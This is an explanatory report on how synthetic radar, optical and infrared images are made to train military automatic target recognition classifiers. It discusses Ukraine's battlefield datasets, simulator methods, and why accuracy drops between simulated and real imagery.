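# Synthetic training data for military surveillance AI: brittleness and data poisoning

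## What surveillance classifiers do and why real training images are scarce

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that assigns a class, such as a type of tank, to an object in sensor data. Satellites, aircraft and drones record far more imagery than people can look through, so armed forces use ATR in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the work of collecting and interpreting information about an adversary and the terrain. Most current ATR software relies on machine learning. Developers give a program thousands of pictures labeled with the correct class, and the program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels.

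How well a surveillance classifier works depends heavily on its training images. For many military targets, suitable images hardly exist, so developers make them with simulators, computer graphics or generative models. These synthetic images can differ from real ones in ways that nobody notices until the classifier fails. An adversary might also tamper with any large collection of training images, real or synthetic.

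### From sensor to analyst

A drone first collects images and sends them to a command post. What the images show depends on the sensor. An optical camera records reflected light and produces the images people read most easily, but it needs daylight and clear air. A thermal infrared camera records the heat that objects give off, so it works at night and shows a warm engine as a bright patch.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) illuminates a scene with its own microwave pulses, sent from a moving aircraft or satellite, and combines the echoes into one image. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026), which the French defence ministry funded, lists the advantages: radar works by day or night and in any weather, and man-made metal structures return a strong echo. But the image looks little like a photograph. A tank appears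 as a cluster of bright points where its plates and corners reflect the pulses back, and the cluster changes as the radar moves around the vehicle.

The next step is detection, in which software searches the frame and draws a box around anything that might be a target. Classification then identifies the object, for example as a T-72 tank rather than a lorry. Finally, a human analyst or operator looks at the marked image and decides what to do.

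Ukraine runs such a chain on a large scale. Its forces share battlefield information through DELTA, a digital command platform whose Vezha tool marks possible targets in drone video. Yurii Myronenko, inspector general at the defence ministry, said in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that the software detects a target and recommends engagement, and the operator decides. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise reports that AI greatly speeds up footage analysis and target recognition but does not usually find, select and engage targets on its own.

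It is harder to establish how well the chain works. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* reports that the software processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time. The ministry gives no false-alarm rate and does not explain how missed targets were counted. Nobody in combat has a complete list of hidden targets, so the 70 per cent is presumably a share of the targets that human observers found by other means.

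Errors also build up from one stage to the next. Suppose a detector finds 70 of 100 vehicles and a classifier names 90 per cent of those correctly. The analyst receives 63 correct labels and 7 wrong ones. A careful analyst may catch some of the 7, but the detector drew no box around the other 30 vehicles, so a person who reviews only the boxes will miss them.

### What a classifier learns

A training picture's label is the right answer attached to it. For classification, the label is the name of a class, and for detection it also includes the position of the box around the object. Developers usually split their labelled pictures into a training set, which the program learns from, and a test set, which they hold back to measure its accuracy.

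Training adjusts a model's settings to minimize its average error over the training pairs (x, y), where x is an image and y is its label. Those pairs are a sample from a distribution, P_train(x, y), which describes how often each kind of image appears with each label. In use, the images come from a different distribution, P_use(x, y). A small average error under P_train is good evidence of a small error under P_use only to the extent that the two distributions are similar. A difference between them is called dataset shift. Testing often doesn't reveal it, because developers tend to draw the test images from the same source as the training images.

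If every T-72 in a training set stood on grass and every lorry on tarmac, a model could reach a perfect score by learning to tell grass from tarmac. Nothing in the training procedure rules this out, and a test set from the same two sites would not expose it.

Brittleness is a sharp loss of accuracy when conditions fall outside the range covered in training, for instance when the T-72 drives onto tarmac. It can happen without an adversary. In data poisoning, an adversary corrupts training pictures or labels to change what the model learns. In evasion, the adversary leaves the training alone and alters the finished model's input with paint, decoys or a false signal.

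Synthetic data consists of training examples produced by a simulator, computer graphics or a generative model, whereas measured data comes from a real sensor. Deng (2023), in *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a primer for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, distinguishes synthetic data that copies the statistical properties of an existing dataset from synthetic data based on knowledge of how something behaves. In Deng's example of the second kind, someone who knows the physics of a set of differently weighted dice can generate throws without ever having thrown them. The distinction matters for target recognition because armies often lack the existing dataset that the first kind requires.

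### Why the right pictures are missing

An army can photograph its own tanks from every side, but it cannot do this with an opponent's, especially the newest ones. It can instead buy or capture older vehicles, build mock-ups, or use whatever images its satellites collect. *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that Western developers outside the war have been working with satellite images, terrain footage and mock-up targets. A mock-up may not reflect radar or give off heat as the real vehicle does, and a satellite can only take images at the times and angles its orbit allows.

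Secrecy also prevents many existing images from being shared. A frame from a combat drone can reveal where a unit operates, what it was looking for and how it attacks. A developer of drone AI for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press that security was the primary concern for this reason. Armed forces therefore restrict access, but the restrictions also block people who could use the data. Deng cites a 2020 survey of US defence personnel in which only 29 per cent said that more than three quarters of the data reached the right people. Among those on active duty, the share was 11 per cent, and 65 per cent said that warfighters spend more time looking for the right data than using it. The survey is six years old and records opinions, not measured data flows, but it suggests that data which seem scarce are often held elsewhere in the same organisation.

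An unlabelled picture is of little use for this kind of training, and labelling is slow. Almost anyone can draw a box around a car in a photograph, but an annotator needs training to tell two Soviet-designed troop carriers apart in a thermal image, and more to read a radar image. Walrus called labelling, data cleaning and the training run itself the most expensive and time-consuming parts of the work, and rated label quality above model quality. In the survey that Deng cites, 32 per cent of civilian defence staff and 13 per cent of active-duty personnel said their agency had systems to label data effectively. In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery for US intelligence, awarded a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over seven years, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026).

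Some targets are rare, and these are often the ones commanders most want to find. Drones film far more infantry and lorries than long-range missile launchers. If a launcher appeared in one of every 100,000 frames, a collection of 5 million frames would contain 50 pictures of it. Most of those might be consecutive frames from one or two flights, and so hardly more informative than a single photograph.

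Real training images also go out of date quickly. Crews weld cages onto tanks to protect them from drones, repaint them, add netting and move only at night, while shelling and the seasons change the terrain. By the time images have been cleared and labelled and a model has been trained on them, they are months old. Deborah Fairlamb, an investor in Ukrainian defence technology, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine's advantage lies in constantly updating its data. If she is right, even a very large archive loses value as it ages.

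One good dataset also does not serve every purpose. Another developer for the National Guard, "Jack", pointed out in the same article that spotting a Shahed attack drone at long range is a different problem from tracking a quadcopter at 200 metres, and that thermal tracking by night differs from optical tracking by day. Each task needs its own training and evaluation.

### The arithmetic of coverage

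For radar it is possible to put rough numbers on the shortage. The echo from a vehicle changes with azimuth, the horizontal direction from which the radar views it, and with depression angle, the angle at which the radar looks down. Camus and colleagues built a training set on a regular grid of both. They took ten vehicles, three depression angles and one image at every half degree of azimuth. A full circle contains 360 ÷ 0.5 = 720 such steps, so the grid needs

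10 vehicles × 3 depression angles × 720 azimuths = 21,600 images.

That grid is modest, covering depression angles of only 16, 17 and 18 degrees. For a radar that might view targets at any angle from 15 to 60 degrees, the same spacing would require 46 angles and 331,200 images. Both totals are for one radar, one ground surface and one configuration of each vehicle.

Camus and colleagues explain why none of these stays fixed in practice. The signature depends on the sensor's frequency, bandwidth and noise, and on the ground, because the pulse bounces between the vehicle and the soil before it returns. It also changes when turrets turn, doors open, or crews attach or remove fuel tanks. When the team varied only the ground, in 30 ways, the original grid grew to 648,000 images. Eight configurations per vehicle would bring it to about 5.2 million, still for one radar and three depression angles.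 Recording each of those images would require an aircraft in the right place and a known vehicle on the ground.

The grid is one team's design choice, not a proven minimum. Neighbouring images are similar, and a model can partly interpolate between them, so an army could probably manage with fewer. But the total number of images is the product of several factors, and coarser spacing in azimuth reduces it only by a factor of two or four.

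The standard public collection of measured images is far smaller. MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) holds radar images that an airborne sensor took of military vehicles, and the usual experiment uses ten classes:

- the T-62 and T-72 tanks
- the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle
- the BTR-60, BTR-70 and BRDM-2 wheeled armoured vehicles
- the 2S1 self-propelled howitzer
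- the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun
- the ZIL-131 lorry
- the D7 bulldozer

The training set has 3,671 images at a depression angle of 17 degrees, and the test set has 3,203 at 15 degrees. The radar imaged the vehicles from nearly every whole degree of azimuth. The BMP-2 and T-72 classes each include three variants with slightly different equipment. The training set is about a sixth the size of the simple grid above and covers one depression angle instead of three.

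MSTAR's main limitation is how little its images vary, rather than how few there are. As far as Camus and colleagues know, all the vehicles stood on the same field. The training and test images therefore show the same ground. They also come from the same sensor, and their depression angles differ by two degrees. With 3,203 test images, a measured accuracy of 90 per cent has a sampling error of about one percentage point either way, or somewhat more because neighbouring views are not independent. This is a fairly precise estimate of a classifier's accuracy on these vehicles in this field, but it doesn't show how the classifier would perform on wet ploughland, with another radar, or against a T-72 with its turret reversed.

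### What the war in Ukraine has changed

Real military imagery has become less scarce since 2022. OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected 2 million hours of battlefield footage by December 2024, according to its founder in The Japan Times (2024). No comparable collection existed when researchers adopted MSTAR as their benchmark.

Ukraine has since turned part of this material into training data and opened it to others. A cabinet resolution of March 2026 let Ukrainian companies and foreign partners train models on the data, which *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine) describes as millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. The platform, Avengers Labs, holds about 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry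 and aerial targets, most of them from DELTA. Germany reached a data agreement with Kyiv in April, and Britain signed one in August (Antoniuk, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, 2026). Britain is considering using the data for decision support and target identification, according to a defence source cited in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026). Denmark followed on 18 November (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI*, 2026). A separate Ukrainian scheme, Brave1 Dataroom, gives more than 100 companies access to visual and thermal images of aerial targets (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*).

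Partners submit their training code to the platform, which runs it without giving them the Avengers pictures. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, adds that Ukraine anonymises the data and delays its release to protect people still fighting. The arrangement reduces secrecy but does not remove it. The delay makes the data less current, and developers who cannot copy the dataset have less opportunity to check it for errors, which also affects how poisoned data could spread through a shared platform.

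Private firms also supply training data. In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, the Virginia company that holds the $708 million labelling contract, expanded its library with a collection drawn from more than 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage. It offers the library to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, told DefenseScoop that the material was labelled and ready for training, but did not disclose where the footage came from.

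On 12 October 2026 Russia's defence ministry announced its own service, which gives drone developers access to processed video of drones in combat, and said that more than 40 organisations had joined, according to Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026). The ministry also said that its specialists had created a common classification scheme and that developers' results would flow back into the service for the military's own models, according to the Russian government newspaper Российская газета's *Минобороны запустило сервис для обучения нейросетей военного назначения. Подробности* (2026). The only accounts of the service are the ministry's. The newspaper describes the archive as video of *successful* drone use. If that is literally true, the archive leaves out the vehicles that drone pilots failed to find, which are the examples a detector most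 needs.

At 30 frames a second, the 5 million frames in these announcements amount to about 46 hours of continuous video, while OCHI's 2 million hours contain more than 200 billion frames. Developers would not want to label all of OCHI's frames, since most show empty fields or repeat the frame before. Even so, the gap fits Walrus's complaint that the shortage is of clean, labelled data, not raw footage.

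Low-altitude daylight and thermal video of the equipment now fighting in Ukraine is therefore plentiful, at least for governments and firms with access. For the common targets in that footage, the argument that developers need simulation because they have no real images is now much weaker. The footage comes from one country, so Kant is wrong to say that it offers "every weather condition, every terrain type". It shows no desert or jungle and little open ocean. Each side mostly films the other's vehicles, which on Ukraine's side include some supplied by Western countries. A force preparing for a war in the western Pacific would find few of the ships and vehicles it expects to meet in either side's footage. Neither side has footage of vehicles that have not yet left the factory.

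Radar is the other large gap. The Avengers data comes from daylight cameras and infrared sensors, according to the British government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (2026). The Brave1 images are visual and thermal, and the Russian ministry refers to drone video. Enabled Intelligence has radar images in its library, but its Ukrainian collection consists of video. Ukraine or its allies may well hold labelled radar images of the same battlefields in secret, but no public radar programme exists on the scale of Avengers Labs. Camus and colleagues still regard simulators as the only viable way to cover the variation that a radar classifier will encounter.

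## How synthetic training images are made

If an army cannot photograph a vehicle, developers can compute what a sensor would record. For radar, they calculate the echo from the vehicle's shape. For daylight and infrared cameras, they render a scene as a computer game does, paste a simulated target into a real picture, or use a generative model to create a new picture.

### A radar image, step by step

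A radar simulator starts from a 3D model of the vehicle, a mesh of small flat facets. Camus and colleagues took one ready-made model per MSTAR class from the internet. They chose not to adjust the models to match the individual vehicles in MSTAR, because an army would rarely know how an opponent had equipped a particular tank.

The developer next gives each facet a material, which determines how strongly the facet reflects radar waves, and chooses the azimuth, the depression angle and the ground beneath the vehicle. If the simulation leaves out radar bounces between the vehicle and the ground, the classifier's accuracy drops by several percentage points.

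The software then computes the reflections using two approximations. Geometrical optics gives the wave's path by treating it as a ray that bounces off a facet like light off a mirror. Physical optics gives the strength and phase (position in the wave's cycle) of the field that the last facet on the path sends back. Echoes reinforce each other when they arrive in step and cancel when they are out of step, so a slight turn of the vehicle can make a bright point disappear.

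The result is a "source image", an ideal radar picture without noise in which every reflection occupies a single point. A real radar smears each point into a spot with fainter side-lobes around it, and its electronics add thermal noise. The last step reproduces both. If reflection k has complex amplitude a_k and lies at (x_k, y_k), then

source image: s(x, y) = Σ a_k δ(x − x_k, y − y_k)

radar image: I(x, y) = |(h ∗ s)(x, y) + n(x, y)|

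Here δ is a point with no width, h is the spot a single point forms in the sensor's image, n is the noise, and the convolution ∗ replaces each point with a scaled copy of h.

Because the sensor step is separate, the simulator only has to compute the reflections once. The training software can then apply a different resolution, noise level, background and target position each time it feeds the image to the classifier. This is a form of domain randomisation, which means varying simulator settings at random so that real conditions are more likely to fall within the training range.

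A real radar focuses the echoes of hundreds or thousands of pulses into one image. Simulators built for speed use a "fast image" mode, which computes the reflections only for the antenna's middle position and writes them directly into the image. This mode therefore omits effects that build up along the flight path, such as gradually shifting shadows and the blur that focusing can leave.

### Two ways to find the reflections

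The French engineering company Scalian DS develops two such simulators, MOCEM and Salsa, and has worked on MOCEM for the French defence ministry for more than twenty years. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2026) gave both programs the same 3D models and materials, so that any difference between the images came from how each handles reflections.

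MOCEM searches for the few shapes that dominate a vehicle's radar echo. A flat plate reflects strongly when it faces the radar. Two plates at right angles return the pulse after two bounces, and three plates that meet like the corner of a box return it after three. MOCEM finds these shapes by projecting the facets onto one another, then computes each echo with a formula. The search is exact, so it does not miss small parts, but it discards arrangements too far from the standard shapes and normally stops at three bounces. MOCEM can also model edges, wires and extra mirror reflections, but the team switched these options off for the training set because mirror reflections alone double the computing time and some of the others need details of the vehicle that an army would not have.

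Salsa sends a dense bundle of rays at the model, follows each one through up to a set number of bounces (five in the comparison) and adds up what returns. Because it doesn't rely on a list of shapes, it captures odd arrangements of surfaces that MOCEM filters out. But the rays can miss a small part that falls between them, and Salsa does not model edge diffraction or wires. Classifiers trained on Salsa's images did almost six points better on measured images than those trained on MOCEM's. One advantage of MOCEM is that it produces an editable list of thousands of reflecting points, so developers can shift or delete some of them to create new variants without repeating the search.

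Neither program solves the full equations of electromagnetism. Exact solvers divide the vehicle, or the space around it, into cells much smaller than the wavelength and compute the field in all the cells at once. MSTAR's radar had a wavelength of about 3 centimetres. At ten cells per wavelength, a common rule of thumb, a tank's outer surface of 100 square metres or so would need about 11 million cells, each of which influences all the others. The solver would have to repeat the calculation for many frequencies and viewing angles. Camus and colleagues add that the result would still be only as good as the 3D model, which rarely matches the real vehicle.

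### What the images cost

MOCEM takes a few minutes per image, but one desktop processor can typically run 32 simulations at once. At three minutes per image, such a machine would need about 34 hours to produce the 21,600 images of the basic grid. Camus and colleagues produced the same number in about seven minutes by running Salsa on a single Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. The full set of 648,000 images, with 30 ground variants, took under four hours.

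Salsa's speed depends on how many rays it sends. The team varied the area each ray represents and regenerated the whole grid at each setting. They then trained five classifiers on each version and tested them on measured MSTAR images.

| Area per ray | Time for 21,600 images | Mean accuracy on MSTAR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm² | about 7 hours | close to 85% |
| 1 cm² | about 7 minutes | 85% |
| 10 cm² | about 1 minute | 81.5% |
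| 100 cm² | about 1 minute | 79.5% |
| 1,000 cm² | about 1 minute | 41.55% |

Cutting the number of rays a hundredfold, from the first row to the second, did not measurably reduce accuracy. Further cuts lowered accuracy by a few points, until it dropped sharply at the coarsest setting, where each ray covers a square 32 centimetres wide and can easily miss a gun barrel. Even at that setting, the classifiers did much better than guessing among ten classes. The time stops falling at about a minute because the program still has to load the model and write the files.

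MSTAR's images resolve details of roughly 30 centimetres, and simulating a sharper radar would presumably require denser rays. For a radar like MSTAR's, computing time is no longer a serious obstacle, since generating the images takes less time than training the classifier, which takes a few hours. It is harder to obtain a 3D model that resembles the vehicle an opponent will field.

### Rendered scenes and pasted targets

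Rendering an optical image follows a similar sequence, with sunlight in place of radar pulses. The developer puts a 3D vehicle into a virtual landscape and sets the light and the camera, and the software computes the colour of every pixel. The scene data includes the vehicle's position, so the software can also write the class label and the bounding box. Satellite images can be made the same way. *Synthetic Data Matters* (2025) describes satellite scenes with random buildings and trees placed along a target city's real street pattern, taken from OpenStreetMap. Every part of the image has a label.

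Modelling a convincing landscape is laborious, and many armies have plenty of real images without targets. In *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024), Camus, Louvigné and colleagues therefore pasted MOCEM's simulated vehicles into measured radar backgrounds. Their software picks a background and up to three vehicles, cuts out the area each vehicle would shadow, fills it with sensor noise, and blurs the edge as the radar would. It then adds the vehicle's echo and computes its bounding box. The software places vehicles anywhere, even on top of buildings and forests, because the team believed impossible positions would make the detector more robust.

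A detector could learn to spot the pasting instead of the vehicle. The team ran two checks for this and scored them by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a detector's boxes that are right with the share of targets it finds. A box counts as right if it overlaps the true one sufficiently. In the first check, the team joined measured MSTAR pictures into larger scenes, where every vehicle stood on its original ground. Two detectors trained on pasted vehicles scored 98.3 and 85.1. In the second, the team pasted in simulated trees and houses, which a detector that had learned to spot seams should have flagged as targets. Average precision stayed below 10. This is good evidence that the detectors were not simply flagging any seam, though trees and houses also differ from vehicles in many other ways.

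Other researchers have made the same compromise. *Deep learning-based object detection of offshore platforms on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (2025) describes inserting synthetic platform clusters into real satellite radar scenes, where real ones were rare. *Unlocking Thermal Aerial Imaging* (2025) describes placing rendered objects on real thermal backgrounds to keep the images close to real ones.

### Images from a text prompt

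A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written description, without needing a 3D model or a background image. Most current ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture matching the description remains. The prompt provides the class label but not the vehicle's position, so a person or another program has to draw the bounding box.

Felter, Sustaita and Starling, of the US Military Academy at West Point, compared this method with rendering in *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition* (2024), published in the journal of the International Test and Evaluation Association (ITEA). They gathered 508 real training images in the style of drone footage, mostly from the war in Ukraine. They then added either 1,254 frames from the game engine Unreal or 810 images that the diffusion model Stable Diffusion generated from roughly 1,000 prompts written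 by ChatGPT. They tested the detector, which had only one class to find, on 183 real images.

The best mixtures improved performance by roughly 10 per cent. The order of training made a clear difference:

- Real and synthetic images mixed together gave the best results, with mean average precision (mAP, the average over all classes) of 70.0 and 71.9 for the two synthetic sources.
- Synthetic images first and real ones afterwards came close behind, at 69.5 and 71.6.
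- Real images first and synthetic ones afterwards gave no significant improvement, presumably because the second round pulled the detector towards the synthetic style.
- Synthetic images alone did not match the real ones.

The study is small, and its design somewhat favours the mixtures. Every model trained for 300 passes through its data, so the model trained only on real images processed fewer than half as many images in total as the mixed ones. Longer training could explain part of the gain. The results also don't show which synthetic source is better, since generated images did better on the validation set and rendered ones did better on the test set.

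The paper describes the labour involved in more detail. A game engine can produce bounding boxes automatically, but the team worked from video clips, 15 of them from YouTube, and labelled every fifth or tenth frame by hand while software filled in the rest. They also sorted through the generated pictures and discarded those with distorted tanks or no tank, but kept some with smaller faults, such as a missing main gun. Such a fault may be harmless when all tanks share a single class, but it could ruin a dataset meant to distinguish one tank from another.

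*Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden et al., 2026) addresses that harder task. A team at TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, trained a detector to distinguish 15 types of military vehicle, including the Leopard, the T-90 and the BTR-80. General-purpose diffusion models were trained on too few images of these vehicles to draw them reliably, so the team adapted the FLUX model to each type using 8 or 24 photographs, then generated 150 pictures per type. A second program drew a box around each vehicle. For comparison, the team rendered 150 pictures per type from 3D models. The table gives the detector's mAP on 449 real test images.

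| Training images | 8 photographs per class | 24 photographs per class |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Generated only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Photographs + generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Photographs + rendered | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Photographs + both | 79.1 | 88.4 |

Rendered images alone scored 26.6, far below generated ones, but they were the better supplement to real photographs, probably because they cover more viewpoints. FLUX tended to show vehicles from the front or slightly to one side, whatever the prompt specified. When the team guided it with outlines taken from the 3D renders, the score for all sources combined rose to 82.7 with 8 photographs, but the benefit was small with 24. Most of the test pictures are close-ups from the web, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on vehicles that fill a few dozen pixels in a drone's view.

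Generated images also add less information than they may appear to. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites an experiment by Geng and colleagues, who trained some classifiers on images from Stable Diffusion and others on suitable real images from Stable Diffusion's own training data. The classifiers trained on real images were consistently better.

### The heat that a colour picture lacks

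Infrared images are harder to fake because they depend on temperature, which an ordinary 3D model or photograph does not contain. *Text2Thermal* (2026) points out that two identical vehicles look different in infrared if one has just been driven. A road that looks the same in colour at noon and at midnight reverses its contrast in infrared.

A physical simulator of infrared images starts by modeling heat. In *VisionSIM* (2026), a solver computes how heat moves through the scene and what temperature each surface reaches. A renderer then calculates the infrared radiation from those temperatures, and a sensor model adds the lag and smear of a real thermal detector.

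Many developers approximate heat instead of computing it. In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) used FLUX to generate 1,362 infrared-like backgrounds and placed 3D drones with an artificial glow in front of them. The 20,000 resulting scenes had correct shapes and automatically generated bounding boxes, but the drones looked too uniform. Real drones have hot and cool parts, and the variation in brightness edges across them was more than four times as high as in the synthetic drones. The scenes also lacked the automatic contrast adjustment of a thermal camera. Training on synthetic scenes alone gave worse results than training on 100 real images for all but one of the detector types. Training on synthetic scenes and then on those 100 images gave better results than training on the real images alone for every type.

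Another method is to convert colour drone footage, which is plentiful and often already labelled, into infrared. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained several converters on three datasets of paired colour and infrared pictures, then applied them to colour images from two other datasets. They tested detectors on real infrared images, using a stricter form of mAP that rewards tightly fitting boxes. On the less familiar dataset, filmed from much lower altitude, a detector trained without the converted images scored 25.6. Training with images from the best type of converter raised the score to between 37 and 41, depending on the settings. Training with real infrared images from the same dataset gave 52.3.

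Just turning the colour images grey gave a score of 33.7. Much of the benefit evidently came from the new scenes and viewpoints, and less from the simulated heat. One converter lowered the score to 21.1. It sometimes moved the vehicles while changing their appearance, so the boxes copied from the colour images no longer fitted.

### Realistic pictures are not always useful ones

Li, Mandakolathur and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection* that trying to fix such defects by making synthetic images look more real can backfire. They trained two detectors on 16 mixtures of real and synthetic drone images, in colour and infrared, and tested them on 1,320 real ones. Some of the synthetic images were plain renders. Others were the same renders retouched by a generative adversarial network, in which one part alters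 images while a second learns to tell them from real ones.

Retouching brought the renders more than five times closer to the real images on a standard measure of brightness, colour and edges, but made them much worse for training. Replacing half of the real images with plain renders lowered mAP by about 2 per cent, while replacing them with retouched renders lowered it by 17 to 20 per cent. One mixture with a larger share of retouched renders did well on one of the detectors. The team treats this as a probable training artefact, and all the other results suggest that retouching made the renders less useful. Detectors trained only on retouched renders still found mines from a height of 5 metres, but almost none from 20 metres. The retouching network worked on images of only 256 by 256 pixels, so it may have blurred away the smallest mines while improving the overall look.

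*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga et al., 2026), a review of the wider field for TNO and the Swedish Defence Research Agency, reports that in several studies, varied images helped more than realistic ones. A developer with a limited budget should therefore probably add more viewpoints, backgrounds and vehicle configurations before improving textures.

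### Choosing a method

The methods differ as much in what they require, and in the labels they supply, as in how their pictures look.

| Method | What it needs | Labels that come free | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar simulation | 3D model, materials, sensor settings | Class, viewing angle, outline | Missing reflections, wrong equipment or ground |
| Rendered scene | 3D models of vehicles and scenery | Class, box, outline | Clean surfaces, too little smoke or bad weather |
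| Pasted target | 3D model, real backgrounds | Class, box | Visible seams, impossible positions |
| Colour-to-infrared conversion | Labelled colour images, some colour-infrared pairs | Class and box from the colour image | Guessed temperatures, shifted vehicles |
| Text-to-image generation | Prompts, plus a few photographs for a specific vehicle | Class only | Missing parts, repetitive viewpoints |

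Text-to-image generation is the weakest choice for a vehicle that nobody outside the opponent's army has photographed well, because the generator has nothing to learn the vehicle's appearance from. An analyst can instead build a 3D model from a few parade pictures and estimated dimensions, but every wrong guess in the model then appears in all the images made from it.

Some developers combine methods to get a generator's variety without losing the labels. Malizia, Enting and colleagues (2026), in *Diffuse the Object, Keep Its Label*, rebuilt a site in 3D from a few unlabelled photographs, placed objects in it and had a diffusion model repaint the rendered images. A mask limits how far the repainting may alter each object, so that its bounding box still fits. On a demining benchmark, a detector trained on these images did at least as well as one trained on a larger set of real, labelled images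 from a different site.

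## Why accuracy falls between simulated and real images

Every method of making synthetic training images leaves some difference between those images and what a sensor records. Learning theory gives an upper bound on the errors this difference can cause, and radar researchers have measured those errors in a series of experiments since 2019.

### A limit on the real error

When the training images are simulated, dataset shift means that the simulator's distribution of images x and classes y differs from the one the sensor meets in use:

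p_sim(x, y) ≠ p_real(x, y).

Since p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), the shift can enter in two ways. The images may look different, for example because the simulated ground is too even, which changes p(x). Or the same image may indicate a different class, which changes p(y | x). If a certain cluster of bright points comes only from T-62s in the simulator but also from some T-72s in the field, a classifier that has learned the simulated rule perfectly will still label those T-72s as T-62s. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes a field that mostly assumes the task stays the same while the images change. Simulated targets meet that assumption only to the extent that their 3D models are accurate.

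Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the standard bound. For any classifier h from a family H, such as all the settings of one neural network,

ε_real(h) ≤ ε_sim(h) + ½ d(p_sim, p_real) + λ.

In words, the error on real images is at most the error on simulated images, plus a measure of distance between the two distributions, plus the error of the best joint model. The terms have exact meanings:

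- ε_sim(h) and ε_real(h) are the shares of simulated and real images that h gets wrong.
- d compares how often two classifiers disagree with each other on simulated images and on real ones. It is twice the largest difference that any pair in H can produce.
- λ is the smallest value of ε_sim + ε_real that any single classifier in H can reach. Call that classifier h*.

The proof takes three steps:

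1. If h gets a real image wrong, then either h disagrees with h* about it or h* is wrong too. So ε_real(h) is at most the rate at which h and h* disagree on real images, plus ε_real(h*).
2. By the definition of d, h and h* disagree on real images at most ½ d more often than on simulated ones.
3. When they disagree on a simulated image, at least one of them is wrong. They therefore disagree there at a rate of at most ε_sim(h) + ε_sim(h*).

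Adding these up gives the bound, because ε_sim(h*) + ε_real(h*) = λ.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier with 1 per cent error in simulation, a distance term of 15 points and a joint error of 5 points could be wrong on up to 21 per cent of real images. The true figure might be much lower, because the bound is often loose. More training on the same simulated images can remove only the 1 per cent simulation error.

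The other two terms are hard to check for the targets that matter most. Developers can estimate the distance from unlabelled simulated and real images, but they need labelled real images to find the joint error, λ. If no friendly radar has imaged a tank, they have no real images of it, labelled or unlabelled, so they cannot use the bound to certify a classifier for it. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) states that if the joint error is too large, a classifier trained on one domain can never be approximately right in the other.

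Training a network until its internal features for simulated and real images look alike may not improve accuracy on its own. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a finding that one network trained this way had a much higher joint error than an ordinary pre-trained one. The training can, for instance, match the features of simulated T-62s to those of real T-72s, even though their labels differ.

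### Clues that exist only in the simulator

Training favours any feature that lowers the average error, whether it comes from the shape of a vehicle or from a mistake in its 3D model. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, compared the free 3D models they had used in MOCEM with photographs of the MSTAR vehicles and found many such mistakes. The lorry was 40 cm too long and lacked its rear bumper and front winch. The bulldozer's blade hung in the air instead of lying on the ground. A log on the back of the anti-aircraft gun had the radar properties of metal.

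The BTR-60 model had parts at the rear that sat too high, forming a corner that sent the radar a strong double-bounce echo that the real vehicle did not produce. A network could learn to identify the BTR-60 by this bright point and be right on every simulated image. The point never appears on real images, so the network would have to rely on whatever else it had learned. The team's classifiers identified 59 per cent of real BTR-60s correctly. The false corner may have contributed to this score, but no one can yet predict from a list of modelling errors which classes will score poorly. The bulldozer scored 82 per cent despite its misplaced blade, and the BRDM-2 had the lowest score, 48 per cent, although the team listed no modelling error for it.

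The ground around the vehicle can also mislead a network. In *Soft Segmented Randomization*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024) compared matching simulated and measured images and found that the background, which radar engineers call clutter, differed in both the average and the spread of its brightness. They then mapped which pixels influenced a network trained on the plain simulated images and found that much of the influence came from the clutter.

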